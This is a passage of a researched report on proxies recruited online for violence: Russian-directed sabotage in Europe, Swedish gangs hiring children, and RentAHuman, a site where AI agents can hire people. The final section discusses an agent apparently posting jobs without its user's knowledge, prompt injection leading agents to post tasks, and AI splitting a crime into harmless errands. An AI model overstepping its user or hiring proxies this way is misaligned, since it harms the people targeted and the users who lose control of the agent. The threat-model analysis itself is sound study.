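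This evidence makes a Russian location likely. It is weaker evidence of who gave the orders, because a propagandist acting on their own initiative could copy a method that newspapers have often described. The choice of target suggests a political motive, because Starmer was a prominent supporter of Ukraine and visited Kyiv with other European leaders around the time of the fires.

Russia denies any part in the sabotage. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the suspicion "false, unsubstantiated" and "ridiculous", according to JOE's *Russia denies involvement in Keir Starmer arson attacks* (2025). When the Associated Press asked President Vladimir Putin in June 2026 about a covert war on the West, he asked what anyone had proven.

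In an earlier London case, prosecutors did present the Russian link in court. In March 2024, a group of British men burned a warehouse in Leyton that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Counter Terrorism Policing said in *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* that the ringleaders, Dylan Earl and a man named Reeves, had willingly acted for the Russian state and that the National Security Act had allowed the charges to reflect this.

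In the Leyton case, the Old Bailey heard that a chatbot operated by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, had "groomed" Earl, according to MCAC's *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot*. This was a statement made in court, not a finding. Telegram uses the word "bot" for any automated account, including very simple ones, so the statement is poor evidence that a language model persuaded anybody. Davis found simple automation elsewhere in these networks. The Direct Action channels ran paid competitions in which people sent photographs of their vandalism to a bot as proof.

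### Disposable agents

Russia had practical reasons to use strangers. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It cites a count by Dragonfly, a firm that sells intelligence on security risks, in which Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024.

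Better evidence about the people who took over this work comes from a dataset kept by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. It covers physical attacks and plots in Europe, and includes any incident, however minor, that the researchers can confidently attribute to the Kremlin. The list includes both pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe and an explosion on a Polish railway line that one train narrowly missed.

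The first edition, in 2025, listed 110 incidents, of which 89 were carried out and 21 were foiled by the authorities. The number of foiled plots is probably too low. People notice a fire even if the police never solve it, but they learn of a plot that was stopped early only if the authorities announce it, and the authorities may stay silent to protect a source or an investigation. Other plots collapse before the police hear of them. Davis describes how the El Money network offered professional graffiti artists a paid project, and all of them pulled out when they saw how odd it was.

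For this reason, it would be wrong to conclude that four out of five such plots succeed. Most of Russia's handlers also asked for much less than Islamic State's handlers did. Almost anyone can put up a poster or spray paint on a wall, and a handler who wants publicity can count a small fire as a success. Comparing that share with the high failure rate of Islamic State's remotely directed plots therefore doesn't show that Russia's handlers are far more skilled.

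ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) brought the totals to 151 incidents and 172 identified perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money. Forty-four had criminal records. About half of the perpetrators had travelled to the country they attacked and left straight afterwards. The largest group was people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe, most often Ukrainians, and many in this group were refugees, unemployed or in debt. Eleven perpetrators were under 18. Criminal networks in Scandinavia also hire minors for violence.

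Only 26 of the perpetrators clearly supported the Kremlin. Earl was one of them, and ICCT reports that he approached the Russian services himself. These supporters often received several thousand euros, while most of the travellers received a few hundred. The researchers attribute the higher pay to the supporters' willingness to carry out more ambitious attacks.

Roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and many did a series of jobs, although the phrase "disposable agent" suggests somebody who works alone and only once. Lavrynovych was typical, having worked for El Money for months and brought in others. El Money's efforts to keep him out of prison suggest that even a disposable agent has some value to a handler once he has shown that he will obey.

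The figures cover only people whom the authorities identified, so they may miss the most careful saboteurs. They also rely partly on what defendants say about their motives, and defendants have good reason to admit to greed and deny loyalty to a hostile state.

Recruiters for the 151 incidents found people through personal ties and in prisons, as well as by hiring strangers online. Friends did much of the recruiting of young people. Many Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Eleven Serbians arrested in 2025, whose acts included leaving pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris, had reportedly trained in Serbia under a twelfth man. One of the three men who attacked the Polish railway had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier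 failed bombing in Ukraine. As with the Sydney aircraft plot, some of the most dangerous operations relied on personal ties and equipment as well as messages.

A network in Lithuania shows how an organisation can check its saboteurs' work. In September 2024 the GRU directed two attempts to burn equipment at a company that makes military supplies for Ukraine. Two men made the first attempt. Two others then travelled from Spain and failed to set anything alight. An intermediary in Spain was also involved, and the network sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Sending one proxy to check on another takes more resources, but it reduces the problem of hidden action because the handler does not have to rely on the saboteurs' word. El Money had no one to do this in London and relied on two seconds of film.

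Handlers could also change the stated reason for an attack to suit the audience. In one case, after a disposable agent had failed to burn down a house, the handlers offered a reward for the job in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. The Direct Action network did something similar on a larger scale. Davis found messages from El Money's accounts offering to fund jihadist violence in England while the network was urging attacks on Muslims. Handlers do not have to believe the stories they tell, and they can keep up contradictory ones if their recruits do not know one another.

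### Why the counts differ

The Associated Press has counted at least 192 attacks since the 2022 invasion, the ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset contains 151 incidents, and German security authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. The three counts measure different things, so they do not conflict.

The Associated Press counts cyberattacks, and its earlier tally of 59 incidents, which AJC published in March 2025, also covered propaganda and espionage. According to its own account in the Taipei Times (2025), the AP includes an incident only when Western officials have linked it to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus, so the list depends on what officials are willing to say. Under that rule, the fires at Starmer's properties would be a difficult case, because the British government has not publicly blamed Moscow.

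The German figure counts suspected cases, which can be recorded before anyone knows who was responsible. Some of the 320 may turn out to be accidents, ordinary crime or the work of domestic extremists. The ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over its four-year period. ICCT explains that attribution is difficult because German authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. The true number of Russian-directed attempts in Germany is probably between 15 and the number of suspected cases, a range too wide to be of much use.

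Any count that requires attribution lags behind events. Of the 41 incidents that the researchers added in February 2026, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025, including 20 in 2024. These incidents came to light only when an investigation ended or new evidence emerged. The latest year in such a dataset therefore tends to be undercounted. The Associated Press data show 26 arson and explosives plots in 2024 and only six in 2025 up to late December, which may reflect a real decline, delayed attribution or both.

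Sabotage incidents linked to Russian intelligence rose by 16 percent in the 12 months to September 2026, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies research paper described in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Dragonfly reports a 62 percent rise in "hybrid attacks", a broader category. *Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition of a hybrid threat. The fact that both studies found an increase is more informative than either percentage. In November 2026 the British defence ministry and MI5, the domestic security service, warned companies that supply Ukraine's forces to expect more sabotage by proxies.

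### Where payment leaves traces

RUSI researchers argue in *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (Euractiv, 2026) that disposable agents join for money rather than ideology, and that Europe's response should reflect this. The ICCT and GLOBSEC data largely support the claim that recruits join for money.

Recruits usually earn a little for an easy job, then more for a harder one. The handler learns from the early jobs whether a recruit is reliable, and the recruit comes to trust that the handler will pay. That trust may explain why Lavrynovych, who had earned money from posters, went on to attack two houses after receiving nothing for the car.

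El Money asked for proof before paying, whereas Islamic State's handlers paid Mohamed Elshinawy in advance. Asking for proof first protects the handler from a recruit who takes the money and does nothing, but it leaves the recruit unprotected, since nobody can sue for payment for an arson. Police now warn possible recruits that they "will not get paid" as promised.

Payments can attract investigators' attention at several points. Transfers in many cryptocurrencies leave a public record, which investigators can follow from one wallet to the next even without knowing who owns them. To spend the money in a shop, a recruit usually has to change it into pounds or euros through an exchange, and exchanges that operate legally in Britain and the European Union have to check their customers' identities. Somebody may also collect the money on the recruit's behalf. Carpiuc, who was promised no more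 than £100 for himself, had that job in London, as the South China Morning Post's *2 men jailed in UK over Starmer arson plot* (2026) reports, and his messages about payment helped to convict him.

Each of these checks works better after an attack than before one. A bank or an exchange has no obvious reason to suspect a young man who receives £500, an ordinary sum for casual work. Elshinawy's wire transfer from Egypt was easier to notice. When a handler does not pay, there is no transfer to detect. Lavrynovych received nothing for the fires in London, so even perfect payment monitoring could only have caught him earlier, through whatever he received for the posters and the paint.

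A series of small payments might still reveal a handler. One transfer of £500 looks innocent, but payments from one wallet to unconnected people in several countries, shortly after acts of vandalism in each, would look suspicious. Cryptocurrency exchanges, police forces and the platforms that carry the advertisements would have to combine their information to see the pattern. Telegram, where most of the contact in these cases took place, has the advertisements and the recruits' replies but not necessarily the payment records.

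### Accusations from both sides of the war

Russia says that Ukraine recruits people inside Russia in the same way. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, regularly announces the arrest of people who it says took orders from Ukrainian handlers through messaging apps. After a bomb killed General Igor Kirillov in Moscow in December 2024, the FSB said that Ukraine had recruited the suspect, a citizen of Uzbekistan, with a promise of $100,000 and a new life in Europe. Sources in Ukraine's security service told reporters that the service had organised the killing, so some of what Russia alleges is credible. But the details of the offer come from the FSB and from a confession the suspect made in custody. Russia's figures for arrests and foiled attacks also come from a party to the war, and outside researchers can do little to check them.

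Ukraine is also a party to the war, and its accusations need similar care. Semafor reported that since 2022 more than 1,100 Ukrainians have been accused of arson, terrorism or sabotage apparently backed by Russia, and that a fifth of them were minors. This total counts accusations rather than convictions, and may include people with other motives. There is some separate evidence that recruiters use this method in Ukraine. Davis found that in April 2025, a few weeks before the fires in London, El Money was offering $1,000 in a Russian-language chat to anyone who would burn a Ukrainian army recruitment office. This time the handler was appealing to men who feared conscription, and also promised Russian citizenship or a way into Europe.

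## Violence ordered online from teenagers in Scandinavia

Criminal networks in Scandinavia, many of them Swedish, also use the internet to hire people, often children, to commit violence. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". The jobs range from threats and arson to bombings and killings. According to OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025), gangs reach minors through Snapchat, Telegram and WhatsApp and offer children as young as 13 up to €20,000, several times what Roman Lavrynovych hoped to earn for burning a car in London.

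The customers mostly want to hurt other criminals. Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) links more than 70 percent of the violent networks on its list to drug trafficking, and describes rivals as their usual targets. Lavrynovych's handler, El Money, wanted publicity, which almost any fire at the right address would provide. But a gang that orders a killing needs the recruit to find and shoot one particular person, which is much harder for a stranger.

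Europol says the problem began in Sweden and then spread, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. ABC News' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* reports that police arrested a minor in Sweden over a shooting outside a Dutch prison, and that a Dutchman was accused of driving the getaway car for two minors after a string of explosions in Germany.

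### Four roles

Europol describes four roles in this kind of violence. The instigator orders the attack, usually from somewhere else, and pays for it. The recruiter finds and contacts someone to carry it out, often over an encrypted messaging app. The enabler provides weapons, transport or money. The perpetrator carries out the attack. Three or more people may share the handler's work in these cases, whereas in London nearly all of it was done from a single Telegram account.

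This division protects the instigator because nobody needs to know the whole chain. The instigator never has to message the perpetrator, and the recruiter can use a false name. An enabler can supply a weapon without knowing who the victim is. Perpetrators may know the least. S-RM (2026), a risk consultancy, writes that recruiters sometimes bring them in only days before an attack, and that these perpetrators have little idea of the motive. Police usually catch the perpetrator first, and a 15-year-old who knows only a username can't tell them much. According to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*, Europol also thinks this division hides the people at the top.

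The roles overlap in practice. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a 21-year-old Swede in Sitges whom they suspect of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that he allegedly trained young recruits to kill with guns and explosives he had supplied. If so, he acted as an enabler and instructor as well as an organiser, and many teenagers could probably identify him.

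A longer chain also has disadvantages for the instigator. A recruiter paid to find a shooter has a reason to exaggerate the shooter's reliability, which repeats the adverse selection problem with another person in between. Each link also adds messages that police may recover from a phone. Europol points out that killings that draw public attention are investigated more thoroughly, so leaders still face some risk when they outsource violence.

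### Why gangs hire minors, and why minors agree

Gangs have a legal reason to prefer children, because Swedish courts cannot punish anyone for a crime committed before the age of 15, and older teenagers face lighter penalties than adults. A child with no criminal record is also less likely to be on a police watch list. In *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), the Norwegian police call the choice of children calculated because it lowers the network's own risk.

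The Norwegian police say that young people agree in return for money, status or a feeling of belonging. Europol says that recruiters use memes and game-like tasks to advertise a life of luxury. Recruits don't need to believe in a cause, as Islamic State's recruits did, or to have run out of money, as Lavrynovych had.

Debt and fear also make some of these children coerced proxies. Gangs may give a child something and then demand a favour. Europol finds that many networks that are very violent towards rivals also punish their own members and collaborators for disobeying orders, partly to warn others. A teenager who knows this has good reason not to back out after agreeing to a job.

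The role of strangers on the internet is easy to overstate. Brå, the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, found in a 2023 study that it is mainly teenagers who recruit younger children and use them as their own workforce, especially for handling drugs. The children most at risk already commit minor crimes, spend time outdoors in poor areas where the gangs are active, or have friends or relatives in a network. Brå also found that children sometimes get a chance to leave when the recruiter goes abroad or to prison and can no longer watch them in the same way, which suggests that much of the control depends on the recruiter living nearby.

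The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) came to a similar view in October 2026, finding that social, economic and local conditions do more than social media to bring young people into crime (Gil, 2026, *Sociala medier inte främsta orsaken till att unga hamnar i kriminella nätverk*). Europol's account and FOI's can both be right. An app makes it quick to offer a job to thousands of teenagers, but the few who accept are likely to be those whose circumstances had already made them open to it. Personal ties mattered in a similar way among Russia's young saboteurs.

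### A killing in 2023

Reuters' *Sweden's youth homes fostered killers, leading to Europe's highest gun crime rates* (2024) describes a Swedish killing that shows how a gang can use debt. The killer was a 14-year-old boy whom the authorities had kept in youth homes since he was eight.

The gang found the boy in the care system. Youth homes, which Reuters calls recruitment grounds, bring together children who have few people looking after them. Gang members helped him escape, which must have seemed kind to him.

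They got him to agree without naming a price. They put him up in a hotel and gave him food, new clothes and cannabis. Six days later they told him it was time to repay them.

The task was a shooting, and the boy and another youth shot dead a 33-year-old man. The result would have been easy to check, since a killing is soon in the news and the second youth could say who had done what.

The gang had in effect paid the boy in advance. Islamic State's handlers had also paid Mohamed Elshinawy in advance, but they could do little from Syria when no attack followed. The gang knew where the boy was sleeping because it was paying for the room, and he had just run away from the adults responsible for him. A handler with only a phone could send a child the same gifts but would find it much harder to collect the debt.

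On the night of 4 October 2025, someone fired nine shots in a street in the Swedish city of Gävle and hit six young people in the lower body. Prosecutors announced in July 2026 that they would take a boy to court for attempted murder. NRK's *Svensk påtalemyndighet* (2026) reports that he was 13 at the time of the shooting, and that prosecutors say he fired on someone else's orders and put 29 people in danger. B.T.'s *Svensk anklager rejser sag mod mindreårig dreng efter skudepisode* (2026) explains that, for especially serious crimes, a prosecutor can ask a court to decide whether a child under 15 is guilty, even though the court cannot impose a sentence. Neither outlet names the person who ordered the shooting or says what the boy was promised.

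### Failed jobs and wrong victims

In March 2025 a hooded stranger opened fire on a group of teenagers leaving a gym in Stockholm and killed a 16-year-old named Rio. Detectives told Rio's mother that he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues (2026) report in *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* that the gunman was another teenage boy who had been recruited to kill.

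Such mistakes follow fairly directly from the method. S-RM points out that inexperienced recruits often don't know the area or the intended victim, which makes them more likely to hurt bystanders. Staying remote protects the instigator, but it also means nobody is at the scene to correct the recruits.

Many of these jobs fail, although no reliable failure rate can be calculated from the public figures. In one year, Danish police arrested up to 20 Swedish teenagers during ordered attempts to kill people, mostly in Copenhagen. Politiken's *Alle vi børn i Gangsterby* reports that courts gave several of them long prison sentences. Swedish figures on explosives also suggest that many jobs fail. From April 2025 to March 2026, Polisen, the Swedish police, recorded 48 attempted bombings and 230 cases of preparation for one. The European Conservative's *Shootings Are Down in Sweden* reports that police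 recorded 181 detonations in the first eleven months of 2025.

Preparation is a crime in itself, so the 230 may include plots that would have collapsed without police intervention. The police figures also cover offenders of every age and motive, so they include bombings that no one ordered online. Still, they suggest that plots that stop short of an explosion are at least as common as explosions. A gang can tolerate that failure rate, as Russia's handlers can, because the person who goes to prison is easy to replace.

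### How many children, and how many arrests

On 15 October 2026 Brå published a report on children in gangs. *Ny rapport om barnen i den gängkriminella miljön* (Hübinette, 2026) gives the report's main figures. The number of children under 15 suspected in murder cases rose from 82 in 2023 to 166 in 2025. Another 759 suspects in 2025 were older children.

These numbers must include many plots and attempts as well as completed murders. Preliminary Swedish police figures show 24 people killed and 41 injured in shootings in the 12 months to June 2026, far too few to account for more than 900 child suspects. They also cover every murder case, whether or not anyone ordered the crime online.

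The size of the increase is uncertain. The European Conservative, a right-wing outlet, reports 158 children under 15 suspected of involvement in murder plots in the first eleven months of 2025, which fits Brå's figure for the full year. But it gives only 36 for 2023, less than half of Brå's 82. Both sources show a rise, part of which may come from police catching more plots early, since each plot they stop can produce several young suspects. Brå's *Barn under 15 år som begår allvarliga brott* (2025) explains that Sweden's official crime statistics leave out crimes by under-15s, so these children do not appear in them.

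There is less evidence from Denmark and Norway than from Sweden. OCCRP reported in June 2025 that Swedish networks were linked to at least 25 violent acts in Denmark within a few months. NTB's *Ungdomskriminaliteten i Oslo går ned* (2026) reports that youth crime in Oslo is falling overall, while serious ordered violence by under-18s is rising. Ordered violence may therefore have different causes from ordinary teenage crime.

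The main international response is Operational Taskforce GRIMM, which Europol set up in April 2025 and Sweden leads. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) lists eight founding countries, and Iceland, Spain and the United Kingdom have since joined. Members share intelligence and investigate across borders, because the instigator, the recruiter and the perpetrator may be in three different countries.

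The task force made 193 arrests in its first six months. TechRadar breaks them down into 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and six instigators. Only about 3 percent were suspected of ordering the violence, which is roughly what one would expect if the layers work as intended. The total had reached 280 by the end of the first year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’*. ABC News reports that the task force had identified more than 1,400 people with links to the trade. These people are suspects, and courts may acquit some of them.

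Police have since arrested people suspected of organising attacks or recruiting for them. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes five such arrests in August and September 2026, three of them in Morocco. The oldest suspect was 31 and two were 21, so some of the suspects are only a few years older than the teenagers who carry out the attacks.

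### Have the arrests reduced attacks?

Shootings in Sweden fell from 390 in 2022 to 270 in 2024. Reuters' *Shootings in Sweden halved in 2025 as police tackle gang crime* (2025) counted 147 in 2025 at the time of writing and credits new policing methods. But the decline started well before GRIMM existed. Johan Olsson, a senior Swedish police officer, attributed the fall in 2024 to the police's growing ability to prevent attacks, while the force warned that demand for violence remained high, according to Skaraborgs Nyheter.

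Bombings, however, rose by a third, from 136 detonations in the first eleven months of 2024 to 181 in the same months of 2025. The European Conservative links this mostly to extortion and unpaid debts between criminals. Gangs may also have switched from shootings to bombings, in which case the fall in shootings overstates the improvement.

Europol is cautious about what arrests achieve. About three-quarters of the 821 networks it considered most threatening in 2024 had dropped off its list by the end of 2025, but it added 533 new ones. It says that networks easily replace arrested members, and that some leaders go on giving orders from prison. Removing one recruiter or weapons supplier could plausibly disrupt many plots at once, because several instigators may depend on the same person. Recruiters were the largest group among GRIMM's early arrests, but no published figures yet show that this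 has happened, and the arrests of August and September 2026 are too recent to judge.

The Swedish government has also proposed tougher rules from March 2027 against adults and others who involve minors in crime (Regeringen, 2026). Reuters' *Sweden prepares prisons for 13-year-old gang killers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government was preparing to send children under 15 to prison instead of into social care, though some experts and lawmakers opposed this. The first measure raises the risk for recruiters, while the second raises it for the children they recruit. If gangs choose children because the courts cannot punish them, a lower age limit gives the gangs a reason to look for even younger ones.

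## A website where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, openly offers people's labour to AI agents, whereas Islamic State's coaches, El Money and the Swedish gangs recruited through apps that most people use for other things. On RentAHuman, workers list their skills, location and hourly rate, and customers post paid tasks, which the site calls bounties. The examples on its home page in December 2026 include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and putting a sign on a busy corner.

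Most of this is ordinary casual work. The site is relevant to the threat model because it lets software find, instruct, check and pay a stranger by sending commands.

Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* names Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani as the site's founders and gives its launch date as 1 February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names the same two people. Krook is probably mistaken in dating the site to 2025 and crediting Matt Schlicht, who is known for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *RentAHuman*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists only Liteplo as an active founder, which may mean that Tani has left. The page describes an active company in San Francisco with a team of three. It also mentions work on an AI-managed laundromat; other companies have run trials of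 AI managers too.

The company counted 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of the launch. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), by a legal commentator who signed up as a worker, cites a later count of 776,000 from the platform. In December, the home page showed 787,000 profiles. Most of the growth came in those first two weeks, when the site was in the news.

### How an agent hires a person

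People use RentAHuman through a web browser. Software can use it through an API (a set of commands that one program sends to another) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools that change something in the world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27 to 65 percent. The paper estimated use from downloads, which may include tools that were never run.

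The person who runs an agent first installs the connection. According to the installation notes in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, the agent can then register its own account or link to a human operator's. After that it can search the profiles, message people, post a bounty and hire someone. Sazabi's own AI agent can connect to the site, and Sazabi's documentation says an agent can also put money into escrow and release it. Sazabi's customers can limit what the agent can do alone by making the connection read-only or switching off individual commands.

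A posting states the task, the pay, the number of places and the proof the customer wants. Workers apply, and the customer or the agent picks among them. With escrow, the customer hands over the money before the work starts, and the worker receives it only after the customer approves the result. This partly solves a problem for workers like El Money's recruits, who relied on a stranger's promise, but the customer still decides whether the work has been done.

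The customer has the usual difficulty of checking work done far away. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected the listings that searches returned on 31 May 2026 and removed advertisements and others that were not real tasks. Of the remaining 779, 37.1 percent asked for a photograph, 26.6 percent for a video and 30.9 percent for proof of the worker's identity. As with El Money's film of the burning car, most of this evidence comes from the person who wants to be paid.

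Workers can see much less about the customer. They get a task description and a display name, which the customer can change. One account used three names in two weeks, including "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI model. The site's data also has a field for the type of customer, but in February 2026 it read "human" on 300 of 303 postings, including every posting that came through the API or MCP.

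The labels have become more varied since then. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 listings were labeled as human, 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Liteplo says that users identify themselves and that most listings come from humans who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, *Hire a human*, 2026). Workers cannot check the labels.

### The first 303 postings

Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, two independent researchers, made the first measurements of the site in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded the 303 public postings, which covered roughly the first two weeks of activity. These offered 12,049 places in total, because one posting can be used to hire many people. A campaign to gain social media followers, for example, might have 500 places at $1 each.

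The site's server gives each customer an identifier that shows how they connected. Of the 303 postings, 204 came from web browsers, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP, which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, account for 99 postings, or 32.7 percent.

The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke postings that offered about a million dollars each. More than a third of the postings paid less than $10.

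Both researchers independently read every posting and marked those that looked relevant to security. They report a kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They then sorted the marked postings into six classes of abuse.

| Class | Postings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk for someone else |
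| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another person in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to ask about its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account on request |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

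The most serious of these are familiar frauds. An advertisement for someone to take another person's job interviews attracts applicants whether or not AI is involved, and the most explicit one on RentAHuman was posted through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional marketplace. That is a higher share than they found on RentAHuman.

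### Who wrote them?

A posting that arrives through the API or MCP does not prove that an AI agent decided to hire someone. A person can send API commands with a short script, or can approve everything an MCP-connected agent does. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and also looked for other signs of automation.

The median gap between consecutive postings was 240 seconds in the programmatic channels and 2,021 seconds on the web. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some accounts reused nearly identical titles, and some told workers to send results to an address where software would collect them. One such address always refers to the computer on which it is opened, so presumably nobody had read the instructions before posting them, since a worker who followed them would have sent the result to their own machine.

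This makes automation likely for the busiest accounts, but a simple program that uploads a prepared list would leave much the same traces as an AI agent. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound, because software that controls a browser looks like a web user. That is reasonable for programmatic activity in general, but not for agents acting on their own initiative, since a person could have been behind any of the 99.

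Of the three routes by which an AI system could come to direct a crime, only misuse appears clearly in the data. The evidence for misaligned agents is suggestive. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without its user's knowledge. If so, it overstepped, though hiring a designer is not a harmful aim.

Mehta and Deshkumar did not observe any hijacked agents, but they think prompt injection could make an agent connected to RentAHuman post a task. Stein says more generally that a hijacked agent can carry out malicious instructions only if it has the tools to do so, and RentAHuman is one such tool.

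YeckehZaare's later sample does not settle who posts the listings either. Three-quarters of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical action, against 44.7 percent of those with a human label. This difference is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for physical work. But the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

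### Problems with the numbers

Several of Mehta and Deshkumar's figures are inconsistent. They give the total number of applications as 50,953, but their breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. Their percentages match the smaller total, and the two totals differ by exactly 21,000, so the larger one is probably a typing error. A typical posting had 29 applicants, which suggests that a handler would have little trouble attracting replies.

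In the site's first weeks, a great many people applied for work, but completed work was much rarer. The paper lists 295 of the 303 postings as wholly or partly filled, although 168 were still open. The 295 seems to count places rather than postings, in which case workers had filled 2.4 percent of the 12,049 places. The breakdown by channel gives 0.8 percent.

Some of the work also went unpaid. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram account as asked and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application and so owed nothing. The Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 had no filled places, so Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers often take the work without paying. Some of those customers may instead have been testing the site or have hired someone outside it.

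Most of the February postings didn't require anyone to go to a particular place. The paper classes 91.7 percent of tasks as remote and 14, or 8.3 percent, as on-site. Fourteen is 4.6 percent of 303 but 8.3 percent of the 168 open postings, which may be where the figure comes from. YeckehZaare found that 48.5 percent of listings in May asked for physical action, a broader measure because it can include tasks done at home, such as photographing an object for a remote customer.

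The $25 price is the median for all postings, including harmless ones, although Mehta and Deshkumar's summary presents it as the cost of the six kinds of abuse. Four of the six kinds had medians of $13 or less.

The paper's kappa of 0.86 is inconsistent with its report that the two researchers disagreed on 24 of the 303 postings. With that many disagreements, kappa could be at most about 0.84. It would be nearer 0.7, which is still decent agreement, because the researchers marked only a small share of postings as relevant to security.

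A larger problem is that the paper's counts of abusive postings don't match. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for such things as requests to create accounts in bulk, and applied them to the same 303 postings. The rules flagged 52 postings (17.2 percent), and the paper counts 51 of these as real abuse and one as a false positive. Yet its six classes of abuse add up to only 35, and two postings belong to two classes each, so the number of separate postings may be as low as 33. At least 16 of the 51 therefore have no class, and the paper does not explain what they were.

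The classes are also broad and may include harmless postings. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance postings asked workers to phone an organisation and report back, and the published example concerned opening hours. Such a call could equally be preparation for a crime or an attempt to correct a map.

The rules' near-perfect score is weak evidence that they would work elsewhere, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same postings they tested them on. Labelling first, which they argue prevented circularity, did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels. But when the rules flagged two borderline postings, the researchers looked again and added both to the abuse count. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the false-positive count. A proper test would use postings the researchers had not seen.

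Their more modest conclusion, that basic screening would have caught much of the early abuse because it was so blatant, is better supported. They saw no sign that the site was screening anything. Whether screening works on larger platforms depends on what information those platforms have.

### A cold drink in Barcelona

On 13 February 2026, an account named "Clawdia" posted a task through MCP. The task was to buy a cold soft drink and hand it to the agent's user at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that evening. Krook quotes the posting, which gave an estimated time of half an hour at most.

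The task is harmless, but it shows every step from software to a physical act. The agent did not need to know anyone in Barcelona, because it could advertise and wait for a reply. The posting specified the object, place, time and recipient, so a worker would have had almost nothing to decide. The recipient could confirm the delivery by looking at the drink, and the agent could then release the money. Neither Krook nor Mehta and Deshkumar report that anyone delivered the drink.

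Mehta and Deshkumar describe the posting as having no apparent human review. They may be right, but the user probably knew about the posting, because he was supposed to be standing at the door. They also labelled it relevant to security, which shows how broad their definition is.

People did carry out some other odd tasks. Pérez Colomé reports that in October 2026 a person stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The customer was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, a listing with no stated reason paid someone €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video.

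The Porto job is more informative for this threat model because the worker accepted a seemingly pointless task in a public place without learning its purpose. When El Money offered Roman Lavrynovych easy money in London, an acquaintance warned him that there must be a catch. A strange task is weaker evidence of a catch on a site where artists and programmers post strange tasks for fun.

That makes a marketplace useful for finding unwitting proxies for a crime split into lawful errands. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that a courier collecting a package, or a contractor photographing a building, would not trigger an alert. No published case shows an AI agent assembling a crime from such errands. Splitting up a violent crime also has limits, because it usually requires an act whose purpose is obvious to the person doing it. Petro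 Pochynok, for example, ran away from the burning car in London.

### Who would be guilty?

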